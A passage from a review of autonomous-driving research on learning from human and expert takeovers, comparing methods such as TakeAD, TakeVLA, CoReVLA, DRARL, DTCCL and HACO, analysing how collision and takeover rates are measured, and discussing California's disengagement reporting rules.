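Few academic groups have access to a fleet, so several have staged takeovers in a simulator. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human with a *privileged expert*, a program that drives with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene. The end-to-end model drove in the CARLA simulator while the expert computed its own actions in the background. The expert took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the model's by more than 0.2.

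Training alternated between two steps. The model first imitated the expert on a mixture of takeovers and ordinary demonstrations, as in DAgger. It then learned from pairs of actions in which the expert's was preferred to its own. After one round, imitation alone raised the success rate from 25.35% to 29.82%, and preference training alone raised it to 33.18%. Using both raised it to 34.88%. The researchers explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but does too little to suppress bad ones.

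They repeated this for five rounds, with 5,799 to 8,596 new samples each time, but the model stopped improving after the fourth. By then, its success rate was 40.83%, less than half of the expert's 83.49%. Liu and colleagues blame the base model, which couldn't recognise the state of a traffic light and so couldn't learn to stop at red from more takeovers.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TakeVLA, a method that also deals with the moments before the takeover. It starts from SimLingo, the model whose collisions Zhong and colleagues studied. SimLingo is a *vision-language-action model*, meaning it writes a short statement of what the car should do and why, then plans a path that depends on that statement.

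The same privileged expert took over for 2.5 seconds if the model failed to slow down behind another car, was about to crash, or was stuck. In the second before each takeover, the expert hadn't acted yet, so there was no correct path to copy. Gao and colleagues therefore trained only the model's language output for that second. They changed labels such as "Decelerate to stay behind" to "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model's path depends on its words, so an earlier warning should make the car brake earlier. Ren and colleagues address the same gap in the data by changing the path instead of the words.

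A final stage used reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. The model tried different statements and lost points if the resulting path led to a collision or strayed from the expert's.

The researchers measured safety margins by average *time to collision*, the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 8 seconds.

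| Training | Driving score | Success | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeover data | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent labels as well | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With labels before the takeover as well | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Almost all of the improvement in success came from the takeover data. The labels for the moments before a takeover added nearly half a second to the time to collision but hardly changed how many routes the car completed. This makes sense because a warning that comes a second earlier gives the car more room in situations it would often have survived anyway.

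TakeVLA's training also shows that a model updated on takeovers can easily lose what it learned before. Each round added about 50,000 samples from takeovers and the moments before them. The model did best when these made up 20% of its training samples, with the rest from its original data, and worst when it trained on them alone. An engineer adding new takeovers would therefore need to keep the old training data or limit how much the model changes in another way, as Ren and colleagues did by freezing most of the network and leaving the targets for ordinary driving unchanged.

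### Staged takeovers with human drivers

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) collected human takeovers in a simulator. Its vision-language-action model drove among other vehicles until it crashed or got stuck. The simulator then replayed the scene to a human driver in a virtual-reality headset, who watched the model drive and took over when the situation became dangerous. The system recorded the camera images, the human's action, the model's earlier action and where the human was looking.

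The model then trained on pairs of actions, with the human's marked as better. In one scene, it was following a car in the rain when that car changed lanes and revealed a broken-down vehicle ahead. Before training, the model treated the road ahead as clear, kept its speed and braked too late. After training, it changed lanes in time. In a scene with thick roadside vegetation, the human slowed down before any pedestrian was visible, and the trained model later slowed down in a similar place in another simulator. A log of last-second takeovers can't provide examples of such early caution.

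The people supervising the model, unlike the expert program, could see only what a driver would see. But the researchers had chosen their scenes because the model failed in them, and a driver who expects trouble will probably react sooner than one who has been on a quiet road for an hour. The takeovers may therefore be better timed than those in a fleet's logs.

The results for all three methods come from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 routes. Its driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, and its success rate is the share of routes completed on time with no violations. The table shows each model's results before and after its full training.

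| Method | Who takes over | Test routes | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Privileged expert | 220 | 61.82 → 71.39 | 25.35% → 40.83% |
| TakeVLA | Privileged expert | 220 | 84.79 → 89.72 | 64.84% → 73.73% |
| CoReVLA | Human in a headset | Dev10, a small subset | 53.26 → 72.18 | 20% → 50% |

The gains can't be used to rank the methods because the models started at very different levels. TakeVLA's base model scored higher than TakeAD's final one. CoReVLA's figures are hard to compare with either because its test was smaller. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, CoReVLA improved from two completed routes to five. Fang and colleagues say their model beat the best earlier method by 7.96 points, but they took that method's score from the full benchmark.

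A simple rule also contributes to TakeAD's score. If the car stands still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front, the rule applies the throttle for one second. Before any takeover training, this rule had raised the driving score from 56.28 to 61.82, a gain more than half as large as the later one from takeovers. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested their model without such a rule, and it scored 86.44, compared with 79.19 for SimLingo.

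### Using a takeover to find practice scenes

A takeover can be useful even if the policy isn't trained to copy the human's driving. It marks a situation that the policy may not be able to handle, which engineers can recreate and use for training. Cao and colleagues' one-shot method does this after a single disengagement, when a human steps in and ends automated driving. With only one case, however, the policy may memorise it or be trained on an event it didn't cause.

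In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continue that work by looking for the cause of a disengagement before training on it. For each road user in the log, a network trained on the policy's past experience predicts 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01%, the program treats the behavior as something the policy never learned to expect. It takes the first such moment as the start of the cause. If every road user behaved as expected, the program classes the takeover as casual and doesn't train on it.

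Suppose a cyclist speeds up at a crossing where earlier cyclists gave way. In some practice runs, the simulated cyclist repeats the recorded dash and reacts to the car only afterwards. In others, the cyclist reacts to the car from the point where the dash began in the recording, and will probably give way. The policy needs both kinds of run, because a policy trained only with reckless cyclists might stop for every cyclist.

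The researchers examined 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. In CARLA, they rebuilt 100 cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 in which a car overtook and suddenly cut in. The policy was trained on fewer than five cases of each type and tested on all 200. The table's "stuck" figures cover cars that neither collided nor passed, and are calculated from the other two figures.

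| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replay of the log | 45% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Cause placed at a random moment | 12% | 39% | 35% | 15% |
| DRARL | 0% | 18% | 6% | 13% |

When the cause was placed at a random moment, the policy collided less often than after direct replay but stopped for too many things. It hardly improved when the practice runs began at the moment of takeover, because by then it was too late to avoid the problem. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either. These results support the idea behind Ren and colleagues' shifts, that the useful lesson comes before the human acts and how long before depends on the scene.

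Zhou and colleagues also report that the program correctly recognised 2,221 of 2,400 casual takeovers (92.5%), but these were frames of normal driving that the researchers had labelled as casual takeovers. Real drivers who take over for no reason may do so in busier or stranger traffic. The researchers had also trained the experiment's policy in CARLA, so the robotaxis' disengagements weren't that policy's failures.

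### Updating buses on fixed routes

*DTCCL* applies the idea to buses, whose disengagements tend to cluster at a few difficult places along the route, such as a busy merge. The system registers a disengagement after 30 frames of automated driving followed by 20 frames of manual driving, which excludes brief touches of the controls. To remove casual takeovers, the developers replayed each case in a simulator and kept only those in which the policy consistently failed, leaving 756 training cases. This filter can discard a real failure if the policy happens to succeed in the replay.

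The program then makes safe and unsafe variants of each case. A safe variant moves the bus slightly or removes vehicles that don't affect it. An unsafe one might add a braking vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision. The policy learns to represent the original and the safe variant as similar, and the original and the unsafe variant as different, by minimising

contrastive loss = −ln(e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))).

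Here a is the cosine similarity between the original and the safe variant, b is the similarity between the original and the unsafe variant, and τ is a constant. With τ at 0.5, the loss is 0.69 when a and b are equal and 0.18 when a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. The policy also imitates the human's correction, but only in the original and safe cases, because the correction might make no sense with another vehicle in the scene. A third term limits how far the new policy moves from the old one.

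In more than 2,500 simulated scenes from past disengagements, the overall driving score was 44.56 before the update, 51.53 after direct imitation and 69.66 after the full method. Imitation with the safe variants alone reached 51.23, so the extra data helped only once the policy also learned to tell safe scenes from unsafe ones. Most of the gain came from larger safety margins and better progress along the route, while comfort fell slightly.

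The paper reports a 48.6% improvement, which doesn't match these scores. The final score is 56% higher than the original policy's and 35% higher than direct imitation's. The paper also calls imitation with safe variants the second-best method, although direct imitation scored slightly higher.

The design requires any new policy to pass tests on ordinary scenes and on disengagement scenes before it reaches the buses. If it fails, the old policy stays in service while more data comes in. Ren and colleagues' benchmark lacks ordinary scenes. The scores reported for this design still come from a simulator, and the paper gives no takeover rates from buses with the updated policy.

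### Finding hard scenes without waiting for a takeover

A fleet's ordinary logs also contain situations that the model would handle badly, even if a human was driving and no takeover happened. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds these by running the model on recorded scenes and checking whether its planned path would hit something or leave the road. This avoids the problem of casual takeovers, but the check would miss other failures that a human supervisor would notice, such as taking the wrong exit or driving in a way that annoys passengers.

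The system rebuilds each difficult scene with Gaussian splatting. A second model, trained on how road users behave, creates up to hundreds of variations, in which another driver might cut in, hesitate or give way. Unlike the traffic in Ren and colleagues' tests, the other vehicles can respond to the self-driving car. Reinforcement learning trains the driving model on these variations, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. To prevent forgetting, training also includes ordinary driving logs and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

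On a public data set, this training improved driving in rare, dangerous scenes more than doubling the amount of original training data did. The researchers, some of whom work at Huawei, then applied it to a production system whose base model had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In an industrial simulator with over 10,000 scenes, the collision rate fell by up to 45.5%.

After training the model in simulation, they also tested it on real roads for about 200 kilometres, and report no disengagements and safer behaviour in critical situations. By the calculation used earlier for HG-DAgger, 200 kilometres without a disengagement is compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 67 kilometres. The base model was already strong and might also have driven that distance without a disengagement. The simulator comparison is therefore better evidence of the training's effect than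 the road test.

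## Measuring collisions and takeovers so that studies can be compared

The success rates of HACO's policy and Ren and colleagues' updated production model are almost equal, but they measure different things. HACO's policy reached its destination on 83% of its test drives, which were whole routes in computer-generated scenes. The production model passed 81.6% of its test scenes, which were short, difficult situations in which a human had once taken over.

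The table lists the main experiments in which people took over and excludes those in which only a program did. "NR" means not reported.

| Experiment | Who took over | Where it trained and drove in tests | Amount of training | Collisions | Takeovers | Success without help | Training runs; people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, test car | Expert driver, with a separate safety driver | Real car, simulated obstacles | Just under 20,000 labels; distance NR | Training: NR. Test: 0 in about 1 km | NR | NR | NR; NR |
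| *Learning to Drive in a Day* | Safety driver | Real car, private road | 195.5 m | NR | 0 in one short test | NR | Best run only; NR |
| Hug-DRL | Expert driver | Driving simulator | 500 episodes | Episode length only (a collision ends the episode) | 14.9% of steps | 100% | 10; 10 |
| HACO | Expert driver | MetaDrive | 30,000 steps | Training: 30. Test: 0.79 per drive | 28% of steps | 83% | 3; 1 |
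| HAIM-DRL | Expert driver | MetaDrive | 30,000 steps | Training: 30. Test: 0.76 per drive | 26% of steps | 85% | 3; 1 |
| H-DSAC, simulation | Expert driver | MetaDrive | 50,000 steps | Training: 32. Test: 0.31 per drive | 30% of steps | 83% | 3; NR |
| H-DSAC, campus | Human operator in the vehicle | Real vehicle, campus roads | 100,000 steps; distance NR | NR | Graph only | One full drive of the training route | 1; NR |
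| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers | Logs from real roads, then reconstructed scenes | 11,162 takeovers; distance NR | Part of the pass mark | NR | 81.6% of 587 hard scenes | NR; NR |

The rows for physical vehicles have the most gaps. Missing distances are a particular problem because a takeover count means little without the distance driven. The production cars' 11,162 takeovers would average about one every 90 kilometres if the cars drove a million kilometres in total, but one every 900 if they drove ten million.

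### What counts as a collision, and per what

MetaDrive's count of safety violations treats clipping a traffic cone the same as hitting a car, and it leaves out driving off the road. Kelly and colleagues recorded road departures separately, and in their test car the cloned policy failed mainly by leaving the road. Under MetaDrive's rule, that policy would have looked as safe as DAgger's, since each had one collision.

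The denominators also differ. Kelly and colleagues report collisions per metre, the MetaDrive studies report violations per drive, and Ren and colleagues report the share of scenes passed. Counting violations per drive makes policies that fail early look safer. In the H-DSAC study, Li and colleagues report 0.12 violations per test drive for a policy trained by behavioural cloning, 0.31 for H-DSAC and 0.39 for the human driver. The cloned policy never reached its destination, so its lower figure does not show that it was safer than the human. Its average return was 59, compared with 353 for H-DSAC. Return mainly rewards progress and speed, so it can serve as a rough substitute for distance. Per 1,000 points of return, the cloned policy had about 2.0 violations and H-DSAC had about 0.9.

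Converting steps into distance requires the car's speed. If HACO's car averaged 30 km/h, it covered 25 kilometres in 50 minutes of training and had about 1.2 violations per kilometre. At 15 km/h, the rate would be 2.4. Both rates are higher than the cloned policy's in the HG-DAgger test car, but HACO was learning from scratch in moving traffic, while the test car only had to pass stationary obstacles.

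Even two studies that use the same simulator and the same unit can give very different results for the same method. After a million steps, SAC had 2,760 training violations in the HACO study and 7,940 in the H-DSAC study. PPO had 24,340 and 45,120. The studies used different scenes and rewards, and these gaps between them are larger than many of the differences between methods within either study. No study has tested HACO and H-DSAC in the same scenes, so their respective 30 and 32 training violations don't show which method is safer.

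The result of a test on hard scenes also depends on the mix of scenes. Cut-ins, which the models handled best, made up about 41% of Ren and colleagues' benchmark, and unprotected left turns about 9%. If all five types of scene counted equally, the updated model's success rate would fall from 81.6% to 75.1% and the original model's from 70.9% to 59.9%, so the improvement would grow from about 11 percentage points to 15. These figures can't be used to predict how often a driver would have to take over on an ordinary journey, because that depends on how often such scenes occur.

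### HACO's training violations, as a total and as a rate

Li and colleagues describe training with HACO as two orders of magnitude safer than training with the reinforcement learning methods. HACO had an average of 30.14 violations, while SAC, the most successful of the methods that learned from a reward, had 2,760, about 92 times as many. But SAC drove for much longer, so the table divides each total by the number of steps the study lists.

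| Method | Training violations | Steps listed | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30.14 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 2,760 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 38.35 | 50,000 | 0.8 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 77.38 | 50,000 | 1.5 |
| GAIL | 3,700 | 36,000 | 103 |

SAC drove 33 times as many steps as HACO and had 2.75 times as many violations per step, so it had about 92 times as many violations in total. Most of HACO's advantage therefore comes from learning in fewer steps, and only a small part from driving more safely per step. At ten steps a second, HACO's car had a violation about every 100 seconds and SAC's about every 36 seconds, and both rates would be unacceptable in a real car.

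We can't tell whether HG-DAgger's shared driving was safer than HACO's. HG-DAgger's rate of 0.8 is lower than HACO's, but it is calculated over 50,000 steps, and the human and the policy shared the driving for only 20,000 of them. The other 30,000 were recorded demonstrations, and the study doesn't report whether any of the 38.35 violations happened during those. If all the violations happened during the shared driving, HG-DAgger's rate was 1.9 per 1,000 steps, nearly twice HACO's, and Intervention Weighted Regression's was 3.9.

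The 36,000 steps listed for GAIL are probably only the demonstrations it learned from. GAIL also has to practise in the simulator, and the results table doesn't list those steps. If the 36,000 steps were the total, GAIL would have collided roughly once every second.

Someone deciding whether to train a policy on a real vehicle needs to know the total number of collisions it will take to reach a given level of skill. HACO and SAC reached almost the same success rate, so the factor of 92 between their totals is a fair comparison for this purpose. A method with half of HACO's collision rate that needed a million steps would still cause about 500 collisions. The collision rate matters more to the people in or near the vehicle, because it measures the danger in each minute of driving. It also shows when a method has a low total only because it stopped early.

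An average rate can also hide how the danger changes during training. SAC's million steps include many from late in training, when the policy was already fairly competent. Its first 30,000 steps were probably much more dangerous than the average, so a comparison over those steps might favour HACO by more than 2.8 to 1.

The small number of runs adds more uncertainty. HACO's total had a standard deviation of 11.36 across its three runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval for the average of about 2 to 58 violations, or 0.1 to 1.9 per 1,000 steps. For SAC, which had five runs, the interval is 1.6 to 3.9 per 1,000 steps. HACO's rate was probably lower, but there are too few runs to estimate the difference precisely.

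### Safety with a guard and without one

All of HACO's training violations happened while a human was ready to take over. The number of collisions in such a session depends on both the policy and the human. Roughly,

collisions under supervision = dangerous situations the policy gets into × share that the human fails to prevent.

If a policy gets into 20 dangerous situations an hour and the human fails to prevent a collision in 5% of them, there is one collision an hour. A more attentive human who fails in only 2.5% of them halves the collision rate with the same policy. Without a human, up to 20 situations an hour could end in a collision.

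In the H-DSAC study, Intervention Weighted Regression had about 49 violations in supervised training, while PPO, which trained without a human, had 45,120. When the finished policies drove alone, their violation rates were nearly the same, at 4.00 per drive for Intervention Weighted Regression and 3.92 for PPO. Intervention Weighted Regression had learned more about driving, since it reached its destination on 70% of drives compared with PPO's 44%. But its low number of training violations is almost useless for predicting how often it would collide without help.

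A study with human supervision should also report how often the human has a collision when driving alone. The H-DSAC study reports 23 violations in 50,000 steps of human demonstrations, or 0.46 per 1,000 steps. During H-DSAC's supervised training, the rate was 0.64. Supervision had brought the rate close to the human's own, so a better learning method could hardly have reduced it much further.

### Three meanings of "takeover rate"

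A study can count takeovers per hour or per kilometre, or measure the share of time under human control.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Distance | 30 km | 15 km |
| Number of takeovers | 60 | 40 |
| Average length of a takeover | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Takeovers per hour | 60 | 40 |
| Takeovers per kilometre | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of time under human control | 5% | 13% |

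The number of takeovers per hour fell by a third, but the number per kilometre rose by a third because the car drove more slowly. The human also drove for more than twice as long in total. A researcher could report progress using the first measure and the opposite using the other two. The average length of a takeover also matters, since a short correction and a long rescue are different kinds of help. HACO's policy was much less successful when the human took over less often but for longer, so fewer takeovers are not always better for training.

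The share of steps driven by the human also depends on which steps a study includes. The H-DSAC study reports an overall intervention rate of 0.70 for HG-DAgger, where the human drove 34,900 of 50,000 steps, and 0.30 for H-DSAC. If 30,000 of the HG-DAgger steps were demonstrations, as in the HACO study, the human drove only 4,900 of the remaining 20,000 steps, when control was shared, or about 25%. The human would then have driven less during shared control than with H-DSAC, but much more overall.

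A takeover rate can fall because the policy improved, the human became more tolerant or tired, or the route was easier. On the Tianjin campus, harder traffic raised the rate.

Tolerance and tiredness both lower the takeover rate, but they affect safety differently. The safety bound in the HACO study includes K, the range of actions that the human allows, and κ, a limit on how often the human lets an unsafe action pass. With K = 1 and the other values from the earlier example, the bound on expected failures is 0.21. It rises to only 0.23 if the human becomes more tolerant of harmless driving and K increases to 3, but to 0.31 if the human becomes tired and κ doubles. In either case, researchers might mistake the drop in takeovers for an improvement in the policy.

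In a simulator, researchers could separate these explanations by saving an early version of the policy and running it again on the same scenes near the end of the session, without telling the human. If the human takes over from the old policy less often than before, the human has changed. An early policy is dangerous in a test car, so researchers could instead show people recordings of its driving and ask when they would take over.

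### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to report every *disengagement*. The former rule in the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) examines the first reports, which seven companies, labelled A to G in the paper, submitted in January 2016.

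| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| B | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| C | 14,945 | 261 | 57 |
| D | 1,739 | 1,031 | 1.7 |
| E | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| F | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| G | 0 | 0 | – |

Company G reported no disengagements because it hadn't tested on public streets. Company A was far ahead of the others, and the gap is too large to come only from differences in reporting. But the reports don't show whether the cars drove on similar roads, so Company D could have had the worst technology or the hardest routes.

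Lv and colleagues report that Company A improved from 744 miles per disengagement in the last quarter of 2014 to more than 2,800 a year later. The first figure is the average of three monthly ratios, so a month with few disengagements has a large effect on it. Dividing the quarter's total miles by its total disengagements gives 593. The company's improvement was therefore less than fourfold if measured from 744 and nearly fivefold if measured from 593, although both starting figures come from the same data.

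The total also combines two kinds of event. In a *passive* disengagement, the system detects its own failure and requires the driver to take over. In an *active* one, the driver decides to take over, as in HG-DAgger, though the system has detected nothing wrong. Company A's distance per passive disengagement rose from 1,026 to 5,749 miles over the year, while its distance per active disengagement roughly doubled, from 3,398 to 6,878 miles. Most of the improvement in the total therefore came from less frequent passive disengagements.

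Companies also had to interpret the rule. Lv and colleagues thought the definition was meant to keep routine disengagements out of the reports, but the causes that companies listed include precautionary takeovers, such as avoiding construction zones or giving a cyclist extra space. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old rule covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones.

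California has now removed this requirement in new regulations approved on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its statement of reasons, the DMV explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over in response to a *dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure*, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for this measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine events.

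The new regulations also expand the reporting of collisions and miles travelled, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Some provisions applied immediately and others were due in the months that followed, so anyone using the 2026 data needs to check which rules covered each period.

The new measure should give a clearer picture of system failures, but it may leave out many of the takeovers that are most useful for training. Lv and colleagues list cases in which a car moved uncomfortably close to a parked one or left too little room when merging. The driver rejects the car's decision in these cases, but no component has necessarily failed, so a company might reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report them. The number of reported events will probably fall when the rule changes, even if the cars and drivers stay the same, so a graph that joined the old and new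 figures would falsely show an improvement.

### What a study should report

Most of the missing figures would take little extra work, because a training program that stores every step already records when the human drove. Repeating the training with more people would cost more, especially on a real vehicle. A study that includes the following would be much easier to compare with others:

1. The amount of driving, in kilometres, hours and steps. Demonstrations, human driving during takeovers and driving by the policy should have separate totals. A study that trains on road logs should give the distance the cars drove to produce them.
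2. The number of collisions, road departures and takeovers, with a definition of each. The study should also say how many separate incidents there were, since a car that hits three cones in one swerve has made one mistake.
3. A confidence interval for every important rate. If there were no collisions, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the distance driven.
4. The criterion for taking over. Readers need to know whether the researchers told people to prevent collisions, correct poor driving or keep traffic moving. They also need to know when a takeover begins, which could be the driver's first movement or the moment the system switches off, and how long takeovers last.
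5. Tests in which the policy drives alone, on scenes that stay the same from one version to the next. These should include ordinary driving as well as hard scenes. On a public road, a safety driver still has to be there, so a takeover for safety should count as a failed drive, with any other takeovers listed separately.
6. Several training runs from the beginning, with the result of every run. Testing one finished policy many times shows how reliable that policy is, but not how often the method produces a good one.
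7. Several drivers, each of whom trains a separate policy. The study should describe their experience, the controls they used and the range of their results. As HACO's failure with a gamepad suggests, a result from one person with one device may not apply to anyone else.
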